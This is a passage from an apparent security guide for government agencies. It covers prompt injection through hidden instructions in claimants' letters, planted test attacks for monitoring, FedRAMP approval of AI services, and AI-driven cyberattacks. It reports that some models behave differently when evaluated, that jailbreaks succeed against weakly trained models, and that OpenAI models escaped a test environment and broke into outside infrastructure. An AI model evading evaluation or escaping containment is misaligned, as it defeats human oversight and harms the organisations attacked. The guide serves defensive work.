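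The agency's change-control rule already requires new tests after a change to the assistant, and it should also require them after a change to the filters. Rerunning old attacks shows whether a change has reopened a known weakness. The red team also needs to write new attacks for the new version. It should keep some attacks secret from the developers, who might otherwise fix only the examples they have seen.

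### Monitoring after deployment

Even a good test covers only the inputs its designers thought of. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), published by NIST as AI 800-4, adds that real users behave in more varied ways than testers and that some models have detected when they were being evaluated. It draws on 87 papers and three workshops with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. The report describes problems but sets no requirements, and it refers readers to OMB memorandum M-25-21 for the federal rules on continuous monitoring.

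Rao and colleagues divide monitoring into six categories. The examples in the right-hand column apply them to the benefits assistant.

| Category | What it covers | Possible measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the system still works as intended | Errors in a weekly sample of summaries |
| Operational | Whether the service is consistently available | How often the search tool fails |
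| Human factors | How people use and understand the system | How often caseworkers correct a draft |
| Security | Attacks and misuse | The share of test attacks the detector catches |
| Compliance | Whether the system follows laws and policies | Replies sent without the required check |
| Large-scale impacts | Wider effects on people | Whether claimants who write in poor English wait longer because the detector holds their letters |

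Workshop participants said they lacked agreed standards for monitoring and often didn't know what to measure. To spot a decline, an agency needs a baseline of the system's normal performance and a threshold at which someone must act. It also needs correct answers to compare with the model's, and these can be expensive because a person has to read each letter and write or check the summary. Other obstacles include a shortage of qualified staff, logs spread across several suppliers' systems, and privacy, since the people who monitor the assistant may have to read claimants' medical details.

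When attacks are rare, a change from a detector's baseline can be hard to interpret. Suppose the detector normally holds 1% of letters and the rate drops to 0.5%. Fewer letters may contain suspicious phrases, or attackers may have found wording that the detector misses. Reading a random sample of the letters that got through would rarely show which. If 10 in every 100,000 letters are malicious, a sample of 1,000 would contain an average of 0.1 malicious letters even if the detector had stopped working entirely.

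Planted attacks are a clearer test. Each month the agency could send 200 test letters through its ordinary upload page, addressed to invented case files, each with a hidden instruction for the assistant to add a harmless code word to its draft. If the detector caught 180 one month and 150 the next, the agency would know something had changed. The red team should vary the wording and make the letters look real, partly because Rao and colleagues list systems that behave differently under observation as an obstacle to security monitoring.

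The agency should also decide in advance what to do when the system fails a monthly test. It could return to the previous version of the model or filter, lower the detector's threshold, or cut off the assistant's access to case files until the red team has tested it again.

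## Protecting agency data and approving outside AI services

The benefits agency can test and monitor its own assistant, but not a chatbot that a caseworker opens in her browser. If she pastes a ten-page medical report into the free version of a public chatbot for a summary, the report is then on a company's servers, under consumer terms that may let the company keep it and train later models on it. This can happen without an attacker, and the agency may never find out.

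### The reported uploads at CISA

On 27 January 2026 Politico reported that CISA's acting director, Madhu Gottumukkala, had uploaded sensitive contracting documents to the public version of ChatGPT the previous summer. According to the copy in the AI Incident Database's *Trump’s acting cyber chief uploaded sensitive files* (2026), four officials at the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), CISA's parent department, said the uploads had triggered several automated security warnings. Mediaite's *Trump’s Cyber Chief Uploaded Sensitive Files To ChatGPT* reports that DHS blocked ChatGPT for all employees at the time and that Gottumukkala had asked for special access soon after he arrived.

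CISA confirmed some of this. IBTimes UK's *Cyber Chief Madhu Gottumukkala Caught in ChatGPT Scandal* quotes an agency email stating that he last used ChatGPT in mid-July 2025, under a temporary exception granted to some employees. The evidence that he uploaded sensitive files is weaker because it rests on the unnamed officials. Senator Grassley (2026), who chairs the Judiciary Committee, treated the claim as an allegation and asked Gottumukkala for the uploaded documents and the findings of an internal DHS review. At the time of the first reports, it was unclear whether that review had reached any conclusions, according to IBTimes UK's *DHS investigates Head of US Cyber Defence Agency Gottumukkala*.

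If the officials' account is accurate, DHS already had the usual safeguards. It blocked the public chatbot, provided an in-house alternative called DHSChat, and had filters that detected the files. But the exception allowed access to the public chatbot, and the filters raised warnings without stopping the uploads. An agency could limit each exception to public information, give it an end date, and set the filters to block uploads from that account instead of only reporting them.

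### Bans, approved tools and filters

An agency enforces a ban on chatbots by blocking their web addresses on its network and devices. This is easy for well-known services, but new ones appear constantly and many ordinary websites now include a chatbot. A caseworker with a ten-page medical report to read before lunch also still has a reason to use a chatbot, and she can get around the block by photographing the report with her own phone.

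Employees have much less reason to use unapproved AI services if their agency provides an approved tool that is good enough. But government versions may have fewer features than commercial ones. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and API Platform for FedRAMP* states that the government version of ChatGPT supports only its chat mode, so an employee who wants another feature has a reason to use a personal account. The shared name adds to the risk, because someone who hears that the government has approved ChatGPT may assume that the approval covers the free version.

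Data-loss filters inspect text and files before they leave an employee's computer or the agency's network. A filter may look for patterns, such as the nine digits of a Social Security number, or for labels such as "For Official Use Only". It may also compare the text with fingerprints, which are short codes computed from protected documents. When it finds a match, it can record the event, warn the employee or block the upload.

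The filter would probably catch the medical report if the claimant's number appeared on it, but it would miss the same history retyped without a name or number, even though a neighbour might recognise the person. Filters also cause false alarms because many harmless documents contain nine-digit numbers. The agency can measure both kinds of error by uploading invented records and ordinary documents from a test account.

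The benefits office should provide the approved tool first, because it is the only one of these measures that produces the summary. Blocking public chatbots then prevents casual use, and a filter catches some of the remaining mistakes.

### Controlling data inside an approved tool

Once staff use an approved tool, the agency has to decide what the supplier may do with the text staff enter and which files the tool may retrieve for each person.

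If a supplier trains a model on caseworkers' prompts, other customers may be able to extract parts of them. The supplier can delete a stored prompt in seconds, but it has no comparably simple way to remove the prompt's influence from a trained model. The agency therefore needs to prohibit such training before anyone uses the tool. A supplier may still adapt a separate copy of the model for one agency, but any employee who can query that copy might extract data from files they aren't allowed to open.

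File permissions are easier to enforce when the model looks up documents as needed. Suppose the benefits agency gives all its staff a chatbot that searches its shared drives. The search software receives the user's identity, finds matching documents, discards those the user can't open and passes the rest to the model. The permission check has to happen before the model receives the text. If the software passes everything to the model and instructs it to keep some of the text secret, the agency is relying on a guardrail.

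Search tools usually work from an index, a copy of the documents' text arranged for fast lookup. The index needs a copy of the permissions too. If a manager removes an employee's access to a folder on Monday but the index updates only on Sundays, the chatbot can still reveal the folder's contents to that employee until Sunday.

The chatbot also inherits any mistakes in the permissions. If a list of disciplinary cases has been in an open folder unnoticed for years, the chatbot may reveal it when someone asks about a colleague. The agency should look for such files before it connects the search tool. The letter-answering assistant needs a credential limited to one case, because even the user's permissions are too broad for it.

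Retention limits reduce how much an intruder could steal from the supplier. If the office processes 2,000 letters a week, a supplier that deletes them after 30 days holds about 8,600 at any time, compared with 104,000 if it keeps them for a year. But agencies are legally required to keep some records, and investigators may need old prompts after an attack. The agency can keep its own copy of this material and require the supplier to delete all other copies, including those in backups and the search index.

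Provenance is the record of where data came from and who has changed it. In May 2025 CISA, the National Security Agency, the FBI and partner agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published *AI Data Security*, guidance that recommends tracking provenance and verifying data with cryptographic hashes. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and almost any change to the file produces a different code. The publisher of a training set can list a hash for each web page it collected. A developer who later downloads the pages can recompute the hashes and discard any page whose hash doesn't match the list.

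This check would stop an attacker who bought an expired web domain and replaced its content, but it would not detect a page that was already malicious when the publisher collected it. The benefits office does not train models, but it can record whether each document in its case files came from staff or from outside, so that its software still treats the man's letter as untrusted months later.

### How FedRAMP moved AI to the front of the queue

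An agency that rents a chatbot can't inspect the supplier's servers itself, so it relies on FedRAMP's assessment. FedRAMP (2025) says it was "in crisis" in late 2024, when just over 350 services had completed the process in 13 years. Final authorisations at that time took more than a year and sometimes nearly two, so a chatbot's model could be out of date before an agency was allowed to use it.

In June 2024 FedRAMP published its Emerging Technology Prioritization Framework, which moved several kinds of generative AI up the queue, including chatbots, coding tools and image generators. The framework followed from President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. FedRAMP removed the framework's web page on 28 January 2025 because of President Trump's order rescinding earlier executive orders, according to its change log (FedRAMP, 2026).

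A narrower priority track followed that summer. The council of federal chief information officers asked for it in a letter of 12 August 2025, GSA reported. GSA is the General Services Administration, the purchasing agency that runs FedRAMP. Six days later FedRAMP (2025) published the entry criteria. The track was for conversational AI that federal workers would use routinely, and each service had to:

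- have business features such as single sign-on, access based on a person's role, and automatic creation and removal of accounts
- keep customers' data separate, and keep anything a model learned from that data inside the customer's environment unless the customer agreed otherwise
- show demand from at least five large agencies, or have the council's recommendation
- be available through GSA's standing list of government contracts
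- be able to meet the requirements of 20x, FedRAMP's new assessment process, within two months

FedRAMP used these criteria to decide which services to review first, not to rank security controls by importance. Some help protect data, but others concern demand and purchasing, and none covers how well a model resists prompt injection. A product that detected hidden instructions in letters would not have qualified, however much it improved security, because it isn't a conversational assistant. GSA acknowledged that the focus on AI would affect the timing of FedRAMP's other projects.

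### What the 20x assessment checks

FedRAMP's older process, Rev5, is based on the control catalogue. A company describes how it meets each control in a baseline, and an independent assessor checks the description and tests the service. According to *FedRAMP Controls*, by the consultancy Elevate Consult, the 2023 baselines had 156 controls at the low level and 323 at the moderate level. Companies also generally needed an agency sponsor, a requirement that GSA promised in *AI in Action* (2025) to remove for AI services.

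FedRAMP 20x, which GSA announced in March 2025, replaces most of the written descriptions with Key Security Indicators, which are outcomes the company must demonstrate, preferably with automated checks. Knox Systems, which sells FedRAMP hosting, counts 56 indicators at the low level and 61 at the moderate level.

The 20x assessment has fewer items than Rev5, but each covers more. For example, FedRAMP's *Key Security Indicators* (2026) links one indicator, on whether a company persistently reviews the effectiveness of its staff training, to at least 12 entries in SP 800-53. Moving from low to moderate doubles the number of controls under Rev5 but adds only five indicators under 20x, so much of the difference between the 20x levels must be in how thoroughly the company proves each indicator.

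Suppose an indicator requires every administrator to log in with a physical security key. The company writes a program that checks its administrators' accounts each night and reports any without a key. An assessor reads the program's code and checks that it covers the right accounts. Agencies can then follow the results over time, and a lapse shows up the next morning instead of at the next annual assessment. But if the program leaves out a group of accounts, it will never report a missing key among them, so the quality of the assessor's check matters a great deal.

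These tests help show that the service around the model is secure, which protects the benefits agency's data from an intruder at the supplier. A company could pass all of them and still supply a model that follows instructions hidden in a letter, so the red team still has to attack the assistant itself.

In May 2026 FedRAMP began to call its approvals "certifications" and replaced the impact levels with classes. Classes B, C and D correspond to the old low, moderate and high levels (FedRAMP, 2026). Class A is a new entry level, open to companies that have a SOC 2 Type II report, in which an outside auditor assesses whether a company's controls worked over a period of months. Once a Class A service has a federal customer, the company has 12 months to begin moving to a higher class. The benefits assistant handles moderate-impact records, so the agency would normally look for Class C.

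### Which AI services have approval

FedRAMP accepted ChatGPT Enterprise for priority review on 2 September 2025, and OpenAI planned at the time to finish the process by early November. The service was certified on 9 January 2026, 129 days after acceptance, according to FedRAMP's marketplace listing. A government shutdown of about six weeks accounts for part of the delay. In December, FedRAMP (2025) expected three AI services to complete their low-level authorisations in January. It also planned to act as the assessor itself for the first time.

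That was much faster than the old process, but the comparison overstates 20x's advantage because the first approvals were pilots at the low level and the priority companies received extra help. On 27 April, OpenAI (2026) announced authorisation at the moderate level for ChatGPT Enterprise and its API, which lets other software use its models.

Perplexity, an AI search company, received the first full Class C certification under 20x on 29 October 2026, according to the compliance company Secureframe. It was the first certification at that level to meet all the rules FedRAMP issued in June rather than the lighter requirements of the pilots. The table shows the position on 3 November, as reported in *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full 'Class C' certification* (Will, 2026).

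| AI service | Status under 20x |
|---|---|
| Perplexity Enterprise and API Platform | Full certification, Class C |
| ChatGPT Enterprise and API Platform | Pilot certification, Class C |
| Google Gemini for Government | Pilot certification, Class B |
| Anthropic's service | Certification process begun |

Nearly 100 products of all kinds had begun the process, but none had full certification at Class B or D. The table does not list every AI model available to agencies, because they can also use some models through larger cloud platforms with Rev5 authorisations.

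Each agency must still decide whether to use a certified service. OpenAI notes that use of its service remains subject to each agency's own policies and authorisation. It is hard to tell how many agencies have given that authorisation. ChatGPT's listing shows one authorisation letter, but FedRAMP stopped displaying reuse figures in July. Will quotes the programme's statement that agencies already use the pilot services widely, though the programme lacks the data to show this.

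The models covered by a certification can also change. *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use* (Kelley, 2026) reports that OpenAI added its GPT-5.6 models to the authorised service in August, weeks after one of its advanced models had taken part in an autonomous cyberattack. According to SC Media's *FedRAMP director warns tech companies against selling to federal agencies* (2026), OpenAI models escaped a restricted test environment in the attack and broke into parts of the AI company Hugging Face's infrastructure.

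Cloud companies once needed the government's approval before making any change that could affect security. FedRAMP's director, Pete Waterman, criticised that rule in an interview with MeriTalk, and the new process relies on notifications instead. The benefits agency should therefore apply its own change-control rule to a new model, whether or not FedRAMP's process requires new tests.

### Whether faster approval weakens assurance

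Former employees told ProPublica that FedRAMP had become little more than a rubber stamp for the technology industry. Its staff fell from 80 in January 2025 to 20 in July, just before the AI track opened. Waterman later told MeriTalk that he hoped to fill 15 new positions within six months.

The pilots lend the critics some support. FedRAMP (2026) reports that assessors in the moderate-level pilot, which had 14 qualifying submissions, were unsure how deeply to test and how much to cover. Two assessors could therefore have given the same result after doing very different amounts of work.

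FedRAMP replies that the old process was slow without being rigorous, because companies spent their effort on paperwork. Under 20x, they have to show continuously that their safeguards work. FedRAMP has also become stricter about what happens after approval. According to SC Media, Waterman argues that companies should not sell to agencies if they cannot fix dangerous flaws quickly. Some incident notices are now due within 15 minutes, according to a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026). A GSA spokesperson told ProPublica that the programme now has stronger oversight and accountability.

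The history of the old process supports FedRAMP on the first point. *Federal Cyber Experts Thought Microsoft’s Cloud Was “a Pile of Shit.”* (Dudley and Burke, 2026) describes the review of GCC High, a Microsoft cloud service for sensitive government data. In late 2024 federal reviewers reported a "lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture", partly because Microsoft had failed for years to explain fully how it protected data moving between servers. FedRAMP authorised the service anyway, after years of review that had identified the problem but not solved it.

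Dudley and Burke also point to a conflict of interest, since independent assessors are hired and paid by the companies they assess. FedRAMP avoided this for the first AI services by assessing them itself. But that meant it both assessed and approved the services, while the White House and agencies were pressing it to get AI tools into use.

The case for 20x also depends on whether agencies read the evidence it produces. GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2026) examined eight cloud systems at four agencies and found that the agencies fully carried out continuous monitoring for only three. Most had a monitoring plan, but they did not always review what the cloud companies sent them. The sample was too small to represent the whole government, and GAO was not studying 20x.

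In his December 2025 letter to FedRAMP's board, Waterman acknowledged that most agencies had not updated their security policies as the law required, and blamed FedRAMP for not giving them a clear starting point. FedRAMP planned sample policies and meetings where its assessors would review the evidence on AI services with agency officials. 20x could provide better assurance than Rev5 did if those officials learn to question the evidence, but it could provide less if they rely on the certification alone, because they will no longer have the written descriptions in which companies had to explain their designs.

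### What contracts have to add

An agency's contract should state what the supplier may do with the agency's prompts and what happens if the supplier's model fails the agency's tests, because FedRAMP does not cover these terms. OMB's memorandum M-25-22, issued in April 2025, sets the main federal rules for buying AI. It applies to contracts from solicitations issued since about the start of October 2025 and to renewals after that date.

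The most important contract term for data is a permanent ban on using an agency's non-public inputs, or the resulting outputs, to train publicly or commercially available AI without the agency's explicit consent. M-25-22 also requires terms that let the agency monitor a system's performance and risks, and that make the supplier give notice before adding new AI features. Other terms guard against dependence on one supplier, for instance by letting the agency take its data and models elsewhere, because an agency that can't switch suppliers has little power to insist that its supplier fix security problems.

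A December 2025 memorandum, M-26-04, added conditions for language models. It implements President Trump's order against "woke AI" and requires contracts to address truthfulness and ideological neutrality. Agencies must also obtain documents such as the supplier's acceptable-use policy and a summary of the model. Although the memorandum's purpose isn't security, a security team can use these documents as a starting point for its own questions.

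General terms leave a lot to the agency. The benefits office could translate them into a contract as follows:

| Subject | Term in the benefits agency's contract |
|---|---|
| Training | The supplier and its subcontractors train nothing on letters, files, drafts or corrections. |
| Retention | The supplier deletes prompts and outputs after 30 days, backups included, and confirms this in writing. |
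| Changes | The agency gets 30 days' notice of a new model and can stay on the old one while it tests. |
| Resistance to attack | The supplier shares its injection test results and allows the agency's red team to test the service. |
| Failure | If the model fails an agreed test, the supplier pays for the extra staff time or the agency may leave. |

Agencies have often neglected the last kind of term. GAO found that agreements for three of the eight cloud systems did not consistently define how to measure performance or what would happen if the supplier fell short. In 2024, it had found that 17 of the 24 large agencies had no guidance requiring a plan to correct such failures. If an agreement sets no consequences, an agency that finds the attack success rate has doubled can do little except complain to the supplier or stop using the assistant.

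### Vetting the model and its components

An agency also needs to know which model it is buying. A supplier may rent its model from another company or build on one that anyone can download, and may send some requests to a third company for search or translation. Any of these companies may receive claimants' data. Since 2 November 2026, each service's page on the FedRAMP marketplace has had a section for the outside resources within its assessment, showing how the service uses them and which are FedRAMP certified. The benefits agency can compare this list with its contract and ask about any company that appears in only one.

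Foreign models raise separate concerns about where data goes and how the model behaves. An employee who types a claimant's history into DeepSeek's app sends it to a company under Chinese jurisdiction. DeepSeek also lets anyone download its models' weights, or parameters, so an agency or its supplier could run a model on American servers and send nothing to China. The concern about the model's behavior would remain.

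CAISI's 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek addressed the second concern, because its testers ran downloaded models themselves. Agents based on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as agents based on leading US models to follow malicious instructions. With a common jailbreak, the model complied with 94% of plainly harmful requests, compared with 8% for the US models. These results are evidence of weak training against attacks, not of a hidden backdoor, and newer models have since replaced the ones tested. An agency considering a current model should repeat the tests instead of judging it by its country of origin.

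Texas, New York and Virginia banned DeepSeek from state government devices in early 2025, and the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026 directed the Pentagon to exclude the company's AI from its systems. M-25-22 is milder, directing agencies to maximise their use of AI developed and produced in the United States.

Banning an AI company is easy to explain and keeps agency data out of that company's app. A ban is harder to enforce against downloaded models, because a supplier can take a Chinese model, train it further and sell it under another name. It also doesn't protect the agency from poorly secured models made elsewhere. A better approach is to require every supplier to disclose the original model and any later changes, and then test the model it delivers.

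An agency that downloads a model itself should also check the file, because some model files can run code when software opens them. Staff should choose a format that stores only numbers, or open the file first on an isolated computer. Comparing the file's hash with the publisher's shows whether anyone altered it in transit, but not whether the publisher's copy was safe.

No available test can rule out a well-hidden backdoor in a model, whichever country it comes from. This gives the benefits office another reason to have the database enforce its one-case rule.

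## Defending agency systems against attackers who use AI

The one-case rule keeps the assistant from opening the wrong file, but it does not protect against someone who breaks into the claimants' upload website or logs in with a caseworker's stolen password. Both kinds of attack, and most of the defences against them, existed long before generative AI. AI mainly affects how fast attackers work, how many targets they can pursue and how much skill they need.

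### What AI changes for attackers

CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), an alert issued on 30 November, covers software in which AI agents carry out stages of an attack that a person would otherwise do. CISA had responded to "numerous" incidents involving these frameworks at federal civilian agencies, state and local governments, and operators of critical infrastructure. Greig (2026), in *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies*, reports that a spokesperson would not say how many federal agencies were affected.

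CISA says AI hacking frameworks let attackers work faster, target more organisations and try more routes into each one, but do not change their techniques or the weaknesses they look for. *AI hacking frameworks are speeding up cyberattacks* (Otto, 2026) reports similar alerts from Switzerland, Italy and Germany.

The clearest evidence of how fast attackers can move comes from Canada, where officials handled incidents in which attackers took less than three hours from choosing a target to gaining privileged access to its cloud systems. In September 2025, Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored group using Anthropic's coding agent against about 30 organisations at once, with AI doing an estimated 80–90% of the work. The FBI says that one framework, Artex, lets people "with minimal technical expertise" run complex attacks on several targets simultaneously. But Greig reports that Microsoft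 has seen evidence that prominent state-backed groups in China have also adopted Artex, so an agency can't assume that an automated attack is the work of an amateur.

AI can also help attackers prepare. GAO describes a June 2026 case in which an attacker had several AI agents test malicious code against different security products to refine ways of avoiding detection.

The increase in attacks is harder to measure. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that in early November software makers were fixing record numbers of flaws, but experts had not yet observed a matching rise in exploitation. Three weeks later, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks assisted by AI. Companies that investigate breaches told Reuters they had seen 30% to 100% more breaches over the previous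 month than a year earlier. That figure covers all breaches, and investigators may not always be able to tell whether an attacker used AI. Several federal departments, including Defense, Treasury and Justice, also disclosed breaches in the autumn, but the disclosures alone do not show that AI caused the increase.

Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that, according to the NCSC, none of the weaknesses behind the British incidents was new. Amazon has described a possible exception, in which Chinese hackers allegedly used a framework called Cairn to find an unknown flaw while breaking into universities in Asia. If such discoveries become common, prompt patching will protect agencies less, because attackers will be able to exploit flaws before patches exist.

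### The UK cyber-range test

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured how far the strongest models can get without human help. It tested three OpenAI models on Zero Energy, a simulated company network. According to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the network's designers had analysed the likely threats, reviewed its security and left no deliberate way in.

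AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models broke into the network in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. A model first completed AISI's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company only in April. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports 12 runs for GPT-6.2 Astra. The quickest took 5 hours 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing.

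Several conditions favoured the models. AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally make them refuse such work, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. Twelve successes are also a small sample. A model with a 78% success rate would still succeed in 12 independent runs in a row about 5% of the time.

Unlike Zero Energy, many real agency networks have a security team, but many also have old software and forgotten accounts that a reviewed design would not include. The safeguards on public versions of the models may give agencies some time. However, the NCSC says attackers already use cheap, capable open models, and anyone who runs such a model on their own computers can try to remove its safeguards.

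After the test, the NCSC advised exposing less to the internet and patching within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). A large agency can't patch everything that quickly, so it needs a way to decide what to patch first.

### A deadline for each flaw

CISA gave federal civilian agencies such a rule on 10 June 2026, shortly after an executive order on AI whose priorities it reflects. Under CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026), a binding operational directive, the deadline for fixing a flaw depends on four questions:

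- Exposure: can outsiders reach the affected machine over a public network such as the internet?
- Known exploitation: is the flaw in CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue, a public list of flaws that attackers have used?
- Automation: can an attacker reliably automate every step up to and including the break-in?
- Control: does the attacker gain total control of the software, or all the information on the system, instead of only part?

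CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree* lists the outcome for each of the 16 combinations of answers, and the table below arranges these outcomes in a grid. "Next upgrade" means the machine's next scheduled major upgrade or rebuild. "Check" means forensic triage, a quick investigation of whether an attacker has already got in.

| | Not automatable, partial control | Not automatable, total control | Automatable, partial control | Automatable, total control |
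|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not known exploited, not exposed | Next upgrade | Next upgrade | 60 days | 60 days |
| Not known exploited, exposed | 60 days | 14 days | 14 days | 3 days |
| Known exploited, not exposed | 14 days | 14 days | 14 days | 3 days and check |
| Known exploited, exposed | 14 days | 3 days and check | 3 days | 3 days and check |

A few rules cover most of the grid. Three or four "yes" answers set a three-day deadline, and the agency must also check for an intruder if those answers include both known exploitation and total control. The deadline for a known exploited flaw is never longer than 14 days.

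The check matters because a patch fixes the flaw but does not remove an attacker who has already used it. Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk* summarises the order of work that CISA's guidance recommends. Within two hours of the flaw's appearance in the catalogue, staff work out whether the rule requires a check. They then collect evidence, starting with the machine's memory, and install the patch within 24 hours. They analyse the evidence and write a report by the end of the third day. Staff collect evidence before patching because a restart could erase what is in memory.

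CISA publishes answers to the last three questions, but agencies have to work out exposure themselves. In *Helping Federal Agencies Meet CISA's Accelerated Remediation Timelines*, Garrity reports that CISA's ratings for automation and control covered only 45.8% of catalogued software flaws in June. His company, VulnCheck, sells ratings that fill the gap. An agency without them has to judge the remaining flaws itself.

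### Three invented flaws at the benefits agency

Suppose a security scan finds three flaws at the benefits agency. The first would let an outsider take over the server behind the upload website, and an attacker could automate the whole break-in. The second is in the case-file database, which outsiders can't reach. Attackers have exploited this flaw elsewhere, but each attack takes manual work and reveals only a little information. The third would let someone already inside the network take total control of the mailroom's scanning software, but they would have to carry out the attack by hand.

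| Flaw | Exposed | Known exploited | Automatable | Control | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upload website | Yes | No | Yes | Total | 3 days |
| Case-file database | No | Yes | No | Partial | 14 days |
| Mailroom scanner | No | No | No | Total | Next upgrade |

These deadlines can change. If the agency takes the upload website off the internet, its deadline moves from three days to 60 days, but claimants will have to post their letters in the meantime. If attackers start using the flaw and CISA adds it to the catalogue, the deadline is three days with a check, whether or not the site is online.

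The most debatable result is postponing the scanner's repair. This makes sense if an intruder would first need to get into the network and then spend hours on this one machine. But CISA warns in its own alert that automated attackers try more routes, and someone who took over the website could attack the scanner next. The grid treats each flaw separately, so it doesn't account for such combinations. The agency should postpone the repair only if the website's server has no connection to the scanner.

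The "not automatable" label may also become less reliable as models improve. FedRAMP now requires cloud companies to assume that an attacker can automate an exploit unless they have evidence otherwise. An agency that made the same assumption could not wait until the next upgrade to fix any flaw in the grid, and the scanner fix would be due in 60 days.

### What changed from the older directives

BOD 26-04 replaced BOD 19-02 and BOD 22-01. BOD 19-02, from 2019, covered systems reachable from the internet and gave agencies 15 days to fix flaws scored as critical and 30 days to fix those scored as high. BOD 22-01, from 2021, created the catalogue of known exploited flaws and gave agencies 14 days to fix newer flaws in it and six months to fix older ones, wherever the machine was (Tenable, *CISA BOD 26-04*, 2026).

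Under the old rules, the agency would have had 15 days to fix the upload website if the flaw had a critical score. The database fix would have been due in 14 days, as it is now, and the scanner fix would have had no deadline. The new directive therefore mainly shortens the time allowed to fix dangerous flaws on exposed machines, sometimes before anyone has seen an attack. It also requires the check for intruders, which BOD 22-01 did not.

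Tenable and other commentators emphasise that agencies may now postpone low-risk repairs. Agencies may leave a repair until the next upgrade only if it does not involve a known exploited flaw. Their burden eases because they no longer treat every flaw with a high severity score as urgent.

### Whether three days is achievable

Organisations have been much slower than the new deadlines require. CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way* quotes two CISA officials citing Verizon's annual study of data breaches, which found that organisations fully fixed only 26% of the flaws in CISA's catalogue in 2025, down from 38% the year before. The median time for a complete fix rose to 43 days, up from 32 according to Heaton (2026), in *Patching by severity is over. Here's what replaces it*. Forty-three days is about 14 times the three-day deadline,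 though these figures are not specific to federal agencies and most organisations had no legal deadline to meet.

Agencies had 180 days to prepare, and they must meet the deadlines from 7 December 2026. Little public evidence shows how many are ready. They have had some practice. In *CISA gives federal agencies until Thursday to address exploited PHP flaws*, DiMolfetta (2026) reports that on 27 October CISA gave them until that Thursday to deal with flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites use. But an emergency order about one product is easier to carry out than a standing rule for every flaw that qualifies.

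FedRAMP (2026) set the same date for cloud companies to follow its new rules on flaws, which it had originally planned to make mandatory in June 2027. A company that isn't ready can keep its certification under a corrective plan until 7 March 2027, after which FedRAMP will revoke it. Most services approved under the older Rev5 process still scan for flaws monthly, which FedRAMP calls insufficient. A flaw that appears the day after a scan could go unnoticed for nearly a month, about ten times the shortest deadline.

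Tod Beardsley, who used to run the catalogue at CISA, said on LinkedIn that he was "dubious" that more than a hundred agencies could meet a three-day deadline. He also expected such deadlines to be frequent. *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), from the law firm Wiley, calls the timelines "aggressive, bordering on unrealistic". It notes that the guidance does not cover flaws that have no patch or that attackers use before CISA has listed them.

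CISA was more optimistic when it issued the directive. Chris Butera, its acting head of cybersecurity, told reporters that agencies should be able to free up time for the most urgent repairs by handling lower-risk ones on a slower schedule. At one large agency that CISA analysed, 1% of flaws fell into the three-day group and 60% could wait for the next upgrade.

Butera and Beardsley could both be right, because 1% of a large number can still mean a new emergency most weeks. Suppose an agency has 50,000 unfixed flaws, counting each affected machine separately. It would have to fix 500 within three days and could postpone 30,000. Staff might finish in an afternoon if the 500 are on laptops that all need the same update, but if they are on servers running different programs, staff may have to test each server first, because a bad update could stop benefit payments. The 1% figure comes from a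 single agency, and it will grow if attackers exploit more flaws or automate attacks on more of them.

The directive therefore seems a sound way to set priorities, but its shortest deadline will probably be hard to meet on complicated systems. CISA's November alert partly fills the gap Wiley identified. If an agency can't patch a machine immediately, it should consider disconnecting it or protecting it another way. For the upload website, that could mean a day or two of paper letters while developers test the update.

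### Which other defences come first

An agency that meets every deadline is still exposed for up to three days, and the Canadian attackers needed less than three hours. The agency therefore needs defences that work while a flaw is still open. CISA's alert recommends about a dozen actions and urges organisations to take all of them at once. If an agency can't, it makes sense to start with the ones that work even when nobody reacts in time.

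**Removing machines from the internet** comes first. An attacker outside the network can't directly attack a machine they can't reach, however fast their software is. CISA and the NCSC both put reducing exposure first in their advice, and it also lengthens some patching deadlines. The benefits agency can't hide its upload website from claimants, but it can take the site's administration page off the public internet. About 31% of breaches now start with an exploited flaw, more than start with stolen logins, according to Verizon figures cited in Heaton. This is a reason to rank exposure and patching ahead of login security.

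**Phishing-resistant multifactor login** is a close second. An ordinary second factor, such as a code sent by text message, fails if an employee types the code into a convincing fake page. A physical security key works only with the real site's address, so a fake page can't capture anything usable. The low-skilled attacker in GAO's February example got into devices that had no second factor. Stolen or exposed logins have also helped AI models. When models from four companies reached real systems during security tests in the summer of 2026, most got in through basic means, including reused credentials (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*).

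CISA tells organisations to remove older login methods, because a security key gives little protection if an attacker can still log in with just a password. Even if every account required a security key, an attacker could still exploit a software flaw without logging in.

**Least privilege and segmentation** limit what an intruder can reach after getting in. Segmentation divides a network into parts and restricts the traffic between them. The benefits agency could allow its upload server to pass letters to the software that converts them to text, and to contact nothing else. Someone who took over the server could then read new letters but not query the case-file database. The same principle limits the AI assistant to one case. Segmentation takes more work than security keys because staff have to find out which connections each system needs, and a mistake can break a service.

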